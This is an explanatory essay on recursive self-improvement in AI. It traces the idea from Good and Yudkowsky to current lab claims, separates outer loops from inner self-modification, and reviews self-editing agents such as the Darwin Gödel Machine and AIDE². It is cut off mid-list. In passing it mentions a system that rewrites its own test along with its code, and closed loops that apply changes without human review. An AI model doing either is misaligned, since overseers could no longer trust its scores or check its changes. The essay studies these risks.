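# Outer and inner recursive self-improvement in AI: how to tell them apart and check the claims

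## What recursive self-improvement means, and its two forms

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve AI in ways that increase the capacity to make further improvements. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was speculation about machines nobody knew how to build. In 2025 and 2026, the leading AI developers began to report how much of their own research their models were doing. The term now covers two processes. In one, AI systems help a company's researchers build the next AI system. In the other, an AI system changes the machinery it runs on and keeps running with the change.

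### What there is to change in an AI system

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. A fixed design, the architecture, determines how the computer combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. A program sets the weights during a training run. It gives the model text to continue or tasks to do, scores the result, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have scored better. It repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. When the run ends, the developer normally freezes the weights, so using the model doesn't change them. Even with access to every weight, an engineer may be unable to tell why the model gave a particular answer.

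On its own, a model of this kind only turns input into output. Developers turn it into an agent that can edit files, run programs and work through a long job by wrapping it in a scaffold (also called a "harness"). The scaffold consists of the code that calls the model repeatedly, the standing instructions or prompts, the tools, and the notes that serve as the agent's memory. It is ordinary software, so a person, or an agent with the right permissions, can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model's weights.

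A successor is a later model or system that an earlier one helped to produce. The two are distinct even if the company sells them under the same brand. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before their public release and sometimes without ever releasing them. The model doing research at a laboratory today may therefore be one that no outsider has tried.

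### Good's chain of machines

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which could then design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

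In Good's argument, one machine designs another, and no machine has to alter itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, presents the argument as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on, each better at AI research than the one before. Good's chain starts with a machine that already beats every human at every intellectual task. Current claims about AI that helps to build AI drop that premise and start from systems that are useful to human researchers but cannot replace them.

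Forethought credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which Good did not use, to a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of some thirty publications with their dates, first lists the phrase under a 2007 book chapter by Yudkowsky. In that chapter, the phrase describes a "seed AI", a system designed from the start to understand and modify itself.

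### Yudkowsky's memory algorithm

Yudkowsky gave "recursive self-improvement" its most precise meaning in December 2008, in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson that fills most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). His short definition is "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms". His longer explanation divides the work of solving any problem into levels. The bottom level is the problem itself, such as building a bridge. The next levels are knowledge (how gravity works), knowledge about how to get knowledge (science, mathematics), and the cognitive algorithms that do the thinking. The top level is whatever produced those algorithms, which is natural selection in the case of humans and, at least at first, the programmers in the case of an AI.

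Suppose someone asks a sufficiently capable AI to write a chess program. It uses its knowledge and algorithms to write the program, and is afterwards the same AI as before. Then suppose it is asked to write something better than algorithm X for storing and retrieving memories. It goes about this in the same way, but if its own memory runs on algorithm X, it can install the improved version in itself. The improved AI then works on the next problem, including the next problem of improving an algorithm it uses. In Yudkowsky's terms, the top level and the bottom level have become one, because the AI itself is now the process that builds its algorithms.

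Yudkowsky deliberately kept this meaning narrow. In the previous weeks, Hanson had compared self-improving AI to human toolmaking. He imagined a firm that repeatedly uses its improved tools to improve them further, and his closest historical example was Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart's team built computer tools for building computer tools, showed the public its first mouse in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson asked why one should expect more from a self-improving AI than from such a firm. Yudkowsky complained in turn about people who call humanity itself self-improving. He wrote that inventing agriculture, and using the surplus to feed more inventors, is different from "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM" (a computer's working memory). People have to accept that distinction before they can argue about whether the two behave alike.

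The 2008 meaning depends on what changes, not on how much improvement follows. Yudkowsky's own examples include a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that optimises itself once, gains perhaps 50 percent in speed and never improves again. Another is EURISKO, an early AI program that revised some of its own rules of thumb, got noticeably better for a few rounds and then stalled. He argues separately that a more capable system would probably keep improving rapidly.

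Yudkowsky explained the word "recursive" with a bond. If you spend the interest every year, your total return after *t* years is *y* = *m·t*, a straight line. If you buy more bonds with the interest, the return depends on what you have already accumulated, so d*y*/d*t* = *m·y*, and the solution is exponential growth. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such an equation, but it does show what feedback is. It applies equally well to both forms of self-improvement, since a company that uses each new model to help develop the next is also reinvesting its interest. So you can't tell from the mathematics of recursion whether the "self" in self-improvement is a single running system or a whole laboratory.

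The word "self" is unclear even in the narrow meaning. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) required an RSI system to get "better at getting better", and noted that after enough rounds most of its original source code would be gone. A program that has replaced nearly all of its parts, one at a time, looks rather like the successor Good described, reached in smaller steps.

### How the phrase moved to the laboratories

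Some later formulations fit either picture. Cunningham quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where an early AI "could design an improved version of itself". The improved version could be the same system after an upgrade or a new system, and the difference mattered little to a reader in 2014.

The LessWrong wiki, a reference work from the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as improving "one's own ability of making self-improvements". It predicts that neural networks, which aren't designed for that purpose, would have a harder time improving themselves than a seed AI, which is designed to do so. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. They have become good at programming and running experiments, which is the work AI researchers do, and people have come to use the term RSI for AI doing that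 work.

OpenAI states in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines RSI as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's report started the phrase spreading on social media. Its definition is close to Good's chain and less like Yudkowsky's memory algorithm, because it requires an AI to build another AI with no human taking part.

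Other definitions require much less. The programmer Willison (2026) files blog posts under RSI, which he describes as "when AI systems help train their successors". According to Cunningham, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has openly used two senses: a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI designs its successor on its own, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the labs speeds up and the speedup compounds. Journalists have used both weaker and stronger senses, following their sources. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained RSI as AI helping speed up AI research. Four weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) tied it to each version of Claude building the next "without human involvement".

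Associated Press reporters Huamani and Ortutay found that leading companies define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, published by the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. Some companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others count only AI that does the work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that a kind of RSI has gone on for years, since people already use one generation of models to write code for the next. Elon Musk said of the models at his company xAI that "every successive model is built by the one before it", and added that the process was not yet fully automated. OpenAI has written of getting "all the way to aligned, full RSI", which suggests that RSI is a matter of degree.

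Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguish three tests for recursive self-improvement (RSI). They count Musk and the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy among those who accept any feedback as enough, and Anthropic's report among the sources that require full autonomy. The third test, which they attribute to Lambert, requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, regardless of how much of the work humans do or which part of the system changes. Although two of them had just written a paper with "Recursive Self-Improvement" in its title, the METR researchers decided against using RSI as a technical term and instead estimate the strength of the feedback. That seems right for forecasting capabilities, but it is less helpful for deciding what kind of process a company is describing.

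### Is the newer use a mistake?

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* (2025), Simon Lermen objects that people have begun to say RSI whenever AI automates AI research, which departs from the original meaning in a way that changes the consequences. The AI Yudkowsky described in 2008 can see how it works, but Lermen argues that present systems have no special insight into their own opaque workings. A present system assigned to AI research may do what human researchers do, such as curating data, tuning parameters and improving the practice tasks on which models train. Lermen gives the example of a model whose working memory is too small for research. Yudkowsky's AI would notice this and edit its memory directly. A present-day model might notice it too, but wouldn't necessarily know how to fix it, because it doesn't understand its own workings.

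Lermen expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and he does not conclude that it is harmless. He also thinks that RSI in the narrow sense will probably arrive eventually, for instance when automated researchers discover architectures that are easier to interpret. He argues that conclusions about one process cannot be assumed to hold for the other, whether they concern the speed of takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) or the chance that a system's goals survive the change.

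Lermen is half right about the history. The phrase did have the narrow meaning in 2008, but the idea of AI building better AI is older. Good's version of it was about successors, so the laboratories are using Yudkowsky's phrase for something closer to Good's idea. Lermen's "true RSI" also combines self-editing with self-understanding, though an agent can have the first without the second. For example, it can rewrite its own scaffold, which is readable code, without any insight into its weights. Such an agent modifies itself but has little of the self-transparency on which Lermen's argument depends.

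Another distinction, from a 2026 online discussion, is between "easy" and "hard" RSI. In easy RSI, AIs replace the human researchers at a company and develop other, better AIs. In hard RSI, an AI makes itself more efficient by changing something other than the values of its weights, while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. An example would be a language model that replaces one type of internal component with another without breaking itself. The person who gave this example called it completely unrealistic and said he would not be surprised if neural networks could not do this at all.

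In the replies, commenters questioned the boundary. One said that it is more of a continuum. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, arguably writes most of the code used to improve Claude Code, but people still take part, and the commenter asked how far out of the loop they have to be before it counts. Another could not see how a system's creating a new version of itself differs from its creating a successor. The answer was that a successor trained from scratch does not inherit what the old model's weights contain, whereas a modified system keeps all of it.

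Improvement cycles differ by degree in how many of their steps, from choosing the goal to approving the change, run without a human decision. This share is called loop closure, and it is separate from both how difficult the improvement is and what the cycle changes. For example, a company could automate every step of building a successor without any system modifying itself, while an agent could modify itself by rewriting its own instructions even if an engineer approved each line. If a system keeps some of its weights and retrains the rest, it is not obvious whether to call the result a changed system or a new one.

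### Outer loop and inner self-modification

In an outer loop, AI systems do part of the work of developing better AI systems, which the developer then uses for the same work. For example, an engineer might ask the company's current model to write a program that removes duplicates from the training text for the next model. When the next model is ready, she gives it a similar job for the one after that. The current model has helped build a better model without any change to its own weights.

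In inner self-modification, a system changes its own weights, learning rule, architecture or agent code, and keeps running with the change. For example, a coding agent that keeps its standing instructions in a text file might submit a faulty program because it didn't run the tests. It then adds an instruction to the file to run them, and works from the edited file from then on, without anyone training a new model. Companies have begun to sell more ambitious versions. *Welcome to August 8, 2026*, from the newsletter The Innermost Loop, relays a claim by the firm Poetiq that its "Metasystem" upgrades its own harnesses, prompts and code, though not a model's weights, with no human intervention. If this vendor's description of its own product is accurate, the Metasystem does inner self-modification at the level of the scaffold. Inner self-modification is broader than hard RSI because it also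 includes changes to a system's own weights, and broader than Yudkowsky's concept because it doesn't require the system to understand itself.

Either process is recursive only if one gain helps produce the next, and somebody has to show that it does. The agent that now runs its tests has become a better programmer, but it may not have become better at editing its instructions. A model that writes data-cleaning programs may save an engineer an afternoon without making the next model arrive any sooner.

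The term "outer loop" can mislead readers of technical papers, because engineers who build agents also use it for an agent that edits another agent's code. They call the edited agent's work on its tasks the "inner loop". These terms describe how the two programs are arranged, which need not involve a developer's research effort or a new model. If the edited version goes on to do the editing, an engineer's "outer loop" can even be a case of inner self-modification.

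Because RSI has so many meanings, the same company can appear to contradict itself. Early in 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told *TIME* that RSI "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon", a remark that Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* repeats. In June, Anthropic wrote of RSI, "We are not there yet." Both statements can be true, because Hubinger meant any help that AI gives to AI development and the company meant a successor built with no human help at all. Neither was describing a system that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Anyone judging a claim of RSI therefore first needs to know which process the speaker means, because each requires different evidence. Checking a claim about an outer loop means examining the developer's research to see what work the models did, what went into the successor, and whether the successor came sooner or turned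 out better for it. Checking a claim of inner self-modification means examining the system itself before and after the change.

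## How to classify a claimed case

When a company says its AI improved itself, the improvement may be a corrected sentence, an edited text file or a new model. Readers can tell these cases apart by asking five questions in order.

1. What changed: an answer, the system's memory, its scaffold, its weights, its learning rule, the pipeline that trains models, or the hardware?
2. Does the changed part belong to the running system that made the change, or to a successor or some other system?
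3. Does the change persist after the task or session ends?
4. Does it alter how the next improvement is made?
5. Who sets the goal, who judges the result, and who authorises the change?

Question 2 separates inner self-modification from an outer loop. Question 4 separates recursive improvement from a one-off gain, and question 5 measures loop closure.

### What changed, and in which system

A model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake has changed its answer, but not itself or its scaffold. An agent that saves a note has changed its memory, and one that rewrites its tools has changed its scaffold. The next items on the list are the weights, the learning rule (the procedure that turns experience into new weights), the pipeline of code, data and tests that a developer uses to train models, and the chips. AI already contributes to chip design. Infobae's *Las 5 maneras en que la inteligencia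 artificial impulsa su propio desarrollo* (2025) describes projects in which AI chose the layout of components on a chip, a technique that Google adopted for several generations of its custom hardware.

A system can modify itself without improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, which has three levels. The lowest is self-modification that need not improve performance. The example is a polymorphic virus, a malicious program that keeps rewriting its own code.

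It matters whose machinery changed. Suppose a customer corrects a support agent. If the agent writes the correction into its memory and uses it for the next customer, it has modified itself. If the company saves the conversation and trains next year's model on it, the correction benefits a successor and leaves the original agent unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line for systems that improve while in use. It counts an improvement only if the active system benefits during the same deployment. If the gain comes only through a separate, later training run, the survey attributes it to training.

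Deeper changes to a system often don't last longer than shallower ones. In test-time training, a model updates its weights while working on a user's query, and the update typically lasts for a session. A line that an agent adds to its own instructions can stay indefinitely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, therefore orders the ways a system can improve during use by how long the change persists. It also notes that a developer can undo a bad weight update, whereas a corrupted skill in a library that many agents share can spread.

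### What makes an improvement recursive

Yampolskiy's two higher levels differ in whether the improvement process itself improves. His "weak" RSI includes neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a model and keeps the best. The search may find an excellent design without getting better at searching. "Strong" RSI improves the ability to improve, and no deployed system has convincingly achieved it, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*. For Niu and colleagues, too, the deciding question is whether a change the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about.

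The most exact version comes from *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which uses the example of a hypothetical robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Adding a corrected grasp to its training data changes the learner. Changing the rule that decides which failed grasps need correction changes the learning procedure. The improver is whoever or whatever devises that rule, such as a person, a search program or a language model. A robot can get better at grasping, and even learn under a better procedure, without any change to the improver.

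For recursion, Luo and colleagues require two experimental results. Write *I*₁ for an improver with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs, and *I*₀ for the same improver without that knowledge. Give both the same new failures, *F*. Each produces a learning procedure, and identical learners then train under the two procedures with equal resources. If *J* measures how well the resulting learner performs, the first requirement is

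*J*(*I*₁(*F*)) > *J*(*I*₀(*F*)).

The second requirement is that the improved improver helps produce its own next version. That version must beat both the improver it came from and a version made from the same improver without access to the acquired knowledge. The latter comparison rules out a gain that would have happened anyway. The physical studies reviewed had not isolated a gain that met both conditions.

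Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, set a lower bar. They define "recursive self-design" by four conditions:

- People can inspect and modify the target system.
- An AI-driven process proposes the changes.
- Feedback from an external task influences which changes survive.
- The surviving versions can serve as starting points for later rounds.

Meeting the last condition shows that a loop can continue, but not that its gains compound. A process could start every round from the best version so far without getting better at finding the next one. These criteria are useful for sorting systems by design, but you need the comparisons of Luo and colleagues before concluding that gains compound.

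### Who decides

Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loop closure. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", a test or another program scores the changes automatically, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers they surveyed fall into the second category.

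These degrees concern who validates a change. Chen and colleagues deliberately take the goal as given, but someone has to choose it. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a project in which agents searched for faster kernels, the small programs that carry out core calculations on a chip. People steered the search throughout by defining the objective, constraints, tests and acceptance rule, and by switching to a different family of models when progress stalled.

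The wording of announcements can blur this difference. According to the Los Angeles Times, when Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a piece of research, it means that Claude can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Whoever writes the prompt still chooses the task. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (RAND, 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues write that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

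An outer loop can run without people and an inner one can be tightly supervised, so a loop's autonomy doesn't determine whether it is inner or outer. Chen and colleagues' SHARP, a method for financial trading agents, lets an agent revise its own trading rules, but only in a form that people can audit, compare with the previous version and roll back.

Autonomy is also separate from recursion, so a single level number can't describe both. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a preprint from September 2026 that ranks systems from Level 1 to Level 5. Development at the lower levels is largely human-led, and the higher levels add the ability to identify weaknesses, choose remedies and eventually improve the process of improvement. But an agent can run a fixed procedure overnight without supervision, which is autonomous but not recursive. Engelbart's team was attempting recursion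 when it built computer tools for building computer tools, even though people made every decision.

### Seven cases

The table applies the five questions to typical versions of each case. The details of a particular system can change an entry.

| Case | What changes | Whose machinery | Persists? | Alters the next improvement? | Who decides | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model revises its own answer | The answer | Nobody's | No | No | The user asks; the model judges | Neither form |
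| A model updates its weights on a user's query | Weights | Its own | Usually for a session | No, the update rule stays the same | The developer wrote the rule; updates run automatically | Inner, one-off |
| A developer trains a model on data the model generated | Weights | The model's own or a successor's | Yes | Better data, same recipe | The developer sets the recipe; a filter judges the data | Boundary case, usually outer |
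| AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of the models it runs on | Training pipeline | A successor's | Yes | Very slightly, through later models | People set the goal, the tests and the acceptance rule | Outer, weakly recursive |
| A model writes its successor's training code | Training pipeline | A successor's | Yes | Yes, if the successor does this work better | The developer's staff, to varying degrees | Outer |
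| An agent edits its own scaffold | Scaffold | Its own | Yes, if it saves the edit | Only if the edit helps with later edits | Usually people choose the test; a program may accept edits | Inner |
| One agent rewrites a different agent | Scaffold | Another system's | Yes | Only if the rewritten agent helps with later rewriting | Usually people choose the test | Outer in form |

The model that revises its answer is included here only because people also call this "self-improvement". It is doubtful that revising even improves the answer. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding by Huang and others that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and sometimes make it worse.

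For the model that writes training code, it matters where the code is used. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* places the feedback loop at the point where AI-written code enters the systems that train, evaluate or improve later models. Code for the company's billing system may save as many hours as training code, but it doesn't enter the loop in this way.

### Self-training on generated data

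In self-training, a model produces some of the data for its own next round of training. In the STaR method, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer, and the model trains on those before the cycle repeats. In Noisy Student, a teacher model labels data for a student model, which then becomes the next teacher.

In Noisy Student, the change clearly goes to a successor. If training instead continues from the weights of the model that wrote the data, you could say that the model has changed itself. But the developer, not the model, usually starts the training run, chooses the recipe and decides whether to use the result. I would therefore classify this as an outer loop rather than inner self-modification, unless the running system starts the update and continues running with the new weights.

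Whether self-training is recursive depends on how strictly you read question 4. Chen and colleagues call self-training "the technical heart of RSI as currently practiced". Luo and colleagues don't count it as recursion by itself, because the recipe for generating, filtering and training on the data stays fixed, even though a better model can write better examples for the next round.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe a study of models learning to write code in which the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward was reliable. In another study, repeated training campaigns preserved what the model had learned but accumulated no knowledge of how to run the next campaign, a condition they call "scientific amnesia". Self-training is therefore recursive only in a weak sense, and only for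 as long as better data keep producing better models.

### AlphaEvolve and the published schemes

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that writes programs, tests them and keeps the best ones for further rounds. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and one of its discoveries was used in Gemini's training. When Google DeepMind announced the system in 2025, it reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important Gemini kernel 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

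The faster kernel benefited later Gemini models but did not change the models inside AlphaEvolve, so this is an outer loop. It is recursive to the extent that Google then runs AlphaEvolve on a model that was ready sooner, or was better, because of the kernel. A saving of 1 percent can't have made much difference to either.

Researchers disagree about how to classify AlphaEvolve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a concrete form of "algorithmic self-improvement". Niu and colleagues call it a direct precursor to RSI, because its rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating programs stay largely fixed. Niu and colleagues are considering AlphaEvolve's own search procedure, which its discoveries do not change. Genewein and colleagues are considering AI development as a whole, and they use "self" in RSI to mean only that the process refers back to itself.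 Specifying which system is supposed to have improved resolves most of the disagreement.

Genewein and colleagues sort recursive self-improvement (RSI) by the route it takes. "Genetic" RSI works through code and designs, including chip designs. "Memetic" RSI works through reusable data, such as tools, proofs, papers and an agent's notes. In "cooperative" RSI, a group of agents specialises and reinvests the resources this frees up. These categories don't separate inner from outer improvement. For example, an agent's edit to its own code and a chip design for the next generation are both genetic, although the first changes the agent itself and the second benefits a successor. The memetic category is also very wide, since it includes any data that saves later cognitive effort, even if nobody uses it to improve AI.

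Chen and colleagues combine their degrees of loop closure with four things a system can improve: its behaviour during use, its behaviour through training, its evaluator (whatever defines "better"), and the research process. They note that improvement in the research process compounds across systems rather than within one, which is close to the idea of an outer loop. But their category for improvement during use groups a corrected answer with an agent that rewrites its own code. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates those two by persistence, which it uses as a dimension alongside what the system can modify and how closed the loop is. It reserves the term "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. None of these dimensions shows which system's machinery changed.

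The papers disagree more sharply about the role of an external test. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator "bounded", and reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement without such an evaluator. Li and colleagues make an external test a condition of recursive self-design. An agent that rewrites its own code and keeps whatever scores better on a fixed benchmark is therefore a good example for Li and colleagues but at most a halfway case for Chen and colleagues. The five questions separate whether the agent has become better at improving itself (question 4) from who controls the benchmark (question 5). This separation is useful because, if a system rewrites its test along with its code, you can no longer judge from a higher score whether it got better.

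### The same weights with a rewritten scaffold

Suppose an agent runs on a frozen model and rewrites its tools, its prompts and the code that controls when it stops. The new scaffold then replaces the old one. You could say that the agent has changed itself, or that it has built a different agent around the same model.

The literature supports both descriptions. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) defines the system as a pair, *S* = (*W*, *C*), where *W* is the frozen weights and *C* is the changeable code around them, so changing *C* changes the system. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes the same kind of loop as improving an "external artifact" while the model stays frozen. Li and colleagues accept a scaffold as a target of self-design if it materially changes how the agent uses the model. They consider a different number of retries weak evidence, and a new editing tool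 or a new way of ranking candidate solutions stronger evidence.

One experiment gives some support to the view that scaffold changes are shallow. In *SIA* (2026), an AI system worked on a kernel used in protein structure prediction. When it changed only the scaffold, the speed-up levelled off at 1.14 times. When it began updating the weights as well, the speed-up reached 14.02 times. The difference is large, but it comes from a single task.

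*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* also gives a reason not to assume that frozen weights limit the gains. Its central proposition is that returns diminish if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed and quality has a ceiling. An agent that writes itself a new diagnostic tool during a run may reach changes that were previously out of reach, in which case the proposition no longer applies. That removes one argument that the gains must level off, but it doesn't show that they will run away.

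The solution is to define the boundary of the system before asking whether it changed itself or another system. The boundary should usually include both the weights and the scaffold, because people deploy the whole agent and its abilities depend on both. If the edited scaffold takes over the same work, memory and permissions, the case is inner self-modification. Some self-editing agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, edit a copy and keep the original in an archive, so the edited copy is strictly a successor. But it is reasonable to treat the whole line of copies as one self-modifying system, because each edited copy has the same weights and most of the same code, and can make the next edit.

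A developer can also replace the model in an agent that keeps the scaffold it wrote for itself. The new weights then come from an outer loop and the scaffold from inner self-modification. If the upgraded agent performs better, you can't tell from its score alone which of the two caused the improvement. To find out, you would have to run the old model with the self-written scaffold and the new model with the original scaffold.

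## Testing a system that rewrites itself

A system classified as self-modifying still has to be tested to see whether its changes helped, and whether one change made the next one easier to find. Researchers have tried to make systems rewrite their whole program, their weights or their scaffold. Most of the measured results concern the scaffold, because a language model can read and edit it like any other code.

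### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He called it a Gödel machine. One component gets on with whatever task the machine has. Another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its environment and its utility function (a formula that scores outcomes). The search continues until it produces a proof of a statement of this form:

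*E*[utility if the machine switches to the new code now] > *E*[utility if it keeps the old code and goes on searching],

where *E* stands for the expected value. The machine then switches. Keeping the old code includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting would be worse. A change to the proof searcher has to pass the same test as a change to anything else, so the machine needs no second program to improve its improver.

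Nobody has built a full Gödel machine that does useful work. By Schmidhuber's standard, a coding agent could adopt the rule "run the tests before submitting" only after proving that the rule raises expected utility. The proof would require a formal description of the agent's billions of weights and of the tasks its users might bring. No such description of the tasks exists, and even with one, the search for a proof would take impossibly long. Some good rewrites would never qualify, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) also prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no general procedure can decide whether a given change to a program is an improvement.

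Later systems therefore replace the proof with a trial. They run the modified version on some tasks and keep it if it scores better. The score is noisy and covers only the tasks in the test, whereas a proof would cover everything the machine will ever do, as long as its axioms are right.

### Changing the weights

The simplest weight-level methods are forms of test-time training, in which the update rule stays fixed. According to Niu and colleagues, these methods may update a few scaling factors inside the network, small add-on sets of weights called adapters, or every weight in the model. One common rule shifts the weights to make the model more confident about the inputs it receives.

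A self-referential weight matrix goes further. Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 1993, and Kazuki Irie and colleagues published a modern version in 2022. An ordinary layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights to get an output. Here the same multiplication also produces instructions for changing the matrix: a key *k*, a query *q* and a step size *β*. Leaving out a normalising step, the update is

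*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ(*v*ₜ − *u*ₜ) ⊗ *k*ₜ,

where *u*ₜ is what the old matrix returns for the key and *v*ₜ is what it returns for the query. The update makes the matrix respond to the key more as it did to the query. Since *k*, *q* and *β* all come from *W*, the matrix determines its own changes, including changes to how it will change later. This is about as literal as self-modification gets, though the researchers still chose the equation, and ordinary training set the starting values. They tested it on small problems, such as learning to classify images from a few examples, and not on anything like a frontier language model.

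In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced self-adapting language models, which write their own training material. Given a passage, the model writes text such as restatements and implications. A program trains the model on that text, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the model more likely to write the kind of material that led to good answers. The model answered 33.5 percent of questions correctly after training on the raw passage, 47.0 percent after training on material it had learned to write, and 46.3 percent after training on material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

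In that experiment, the model did get better at one step of the improvement process, writing its own lessons, but the researchers supplied the questions, the reward and the training procedure. They also found that the model got worse at earlier passages as it absorbed new ones, so a long series of updates could cancel out the gains.

### Agents that edit their own code

In earlier work on automated agent design, one agent did the tasks and another, the meta-agent, improved it. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison used a single agent for both roles. Their agent takes a coding benchmark, and the best version so far then reads the record of earlier versions, picks something to improve and edits its own code. The edited version then takes the benchmark. On a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the score rose from 17 to 53 percent.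 The researchers chose the language model, the benchmark and the rule for picking the best version, and the agent did not change them. Their hope that better coding would help with later rounds of self-editing, "hopefully compounding", was a motivation for the experiment rather than a finding.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of versions instead of a single champion. Each round has four steps:

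1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A routine written by the researchers analyses the parent's past results and its code, and writes an instruction about what to improve.
3. The parent carries out the instruction on a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the copy on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

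The archive matters because a mediocre version can be the ancestor of a good one. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the second step as the bottleneck, because the agent can become a better programmer but can't change the routine that decides what it should work on. The design also assumes that the benchmark measures the skill needed for self-editing. That is plausible when both are programming, but an agent that improved on a poetry benchmark would have no obvious advantage in editing its own code.

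The researchers' own system, which they call a hyperagent, combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the modifications in one program. The modifying agent can edit itself as well as the task agent. The starting version was deliberately simple, with a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The modifying agent received the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. In the main experiments, the researchers still kept the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents fixed.

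Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on the Polyglot coding benchmark, without being designed specifically for coding. They outperformed it at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the Darwin Gödel Machine did poorly unless people customised it. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues switched off either the self-editing or the archive, progress nearly stopped. The hyperagents also gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance across rounds, both of which are changes to the improver.

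### AIDE²: a hundred steps in eight days

The best-documented case is AIDE², from Weco AI, which developed the research agent AIDE. Weco announced AIDE² in July 2026, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave the full account in September.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner one, a research agent receives some working code, a score to raise and a fixed budget in dollars. It edits the code, tests each edit and hands in the version it chooses. In the outer one, another agent edits the research agent. Each outer step goes as follows:

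1. The outer agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the best of them.
2. The new version works through a fixed set of tasks in machine learning engineering, contest-style optimisation problems and the design of scaffolds for other agents.
3. A program scores its solutions on data the new version has never seen, and averages the scores into a grade.
4. If the grade beats the best so far, the outer agent edits this version next. Otherwise it goes back to the previous best.

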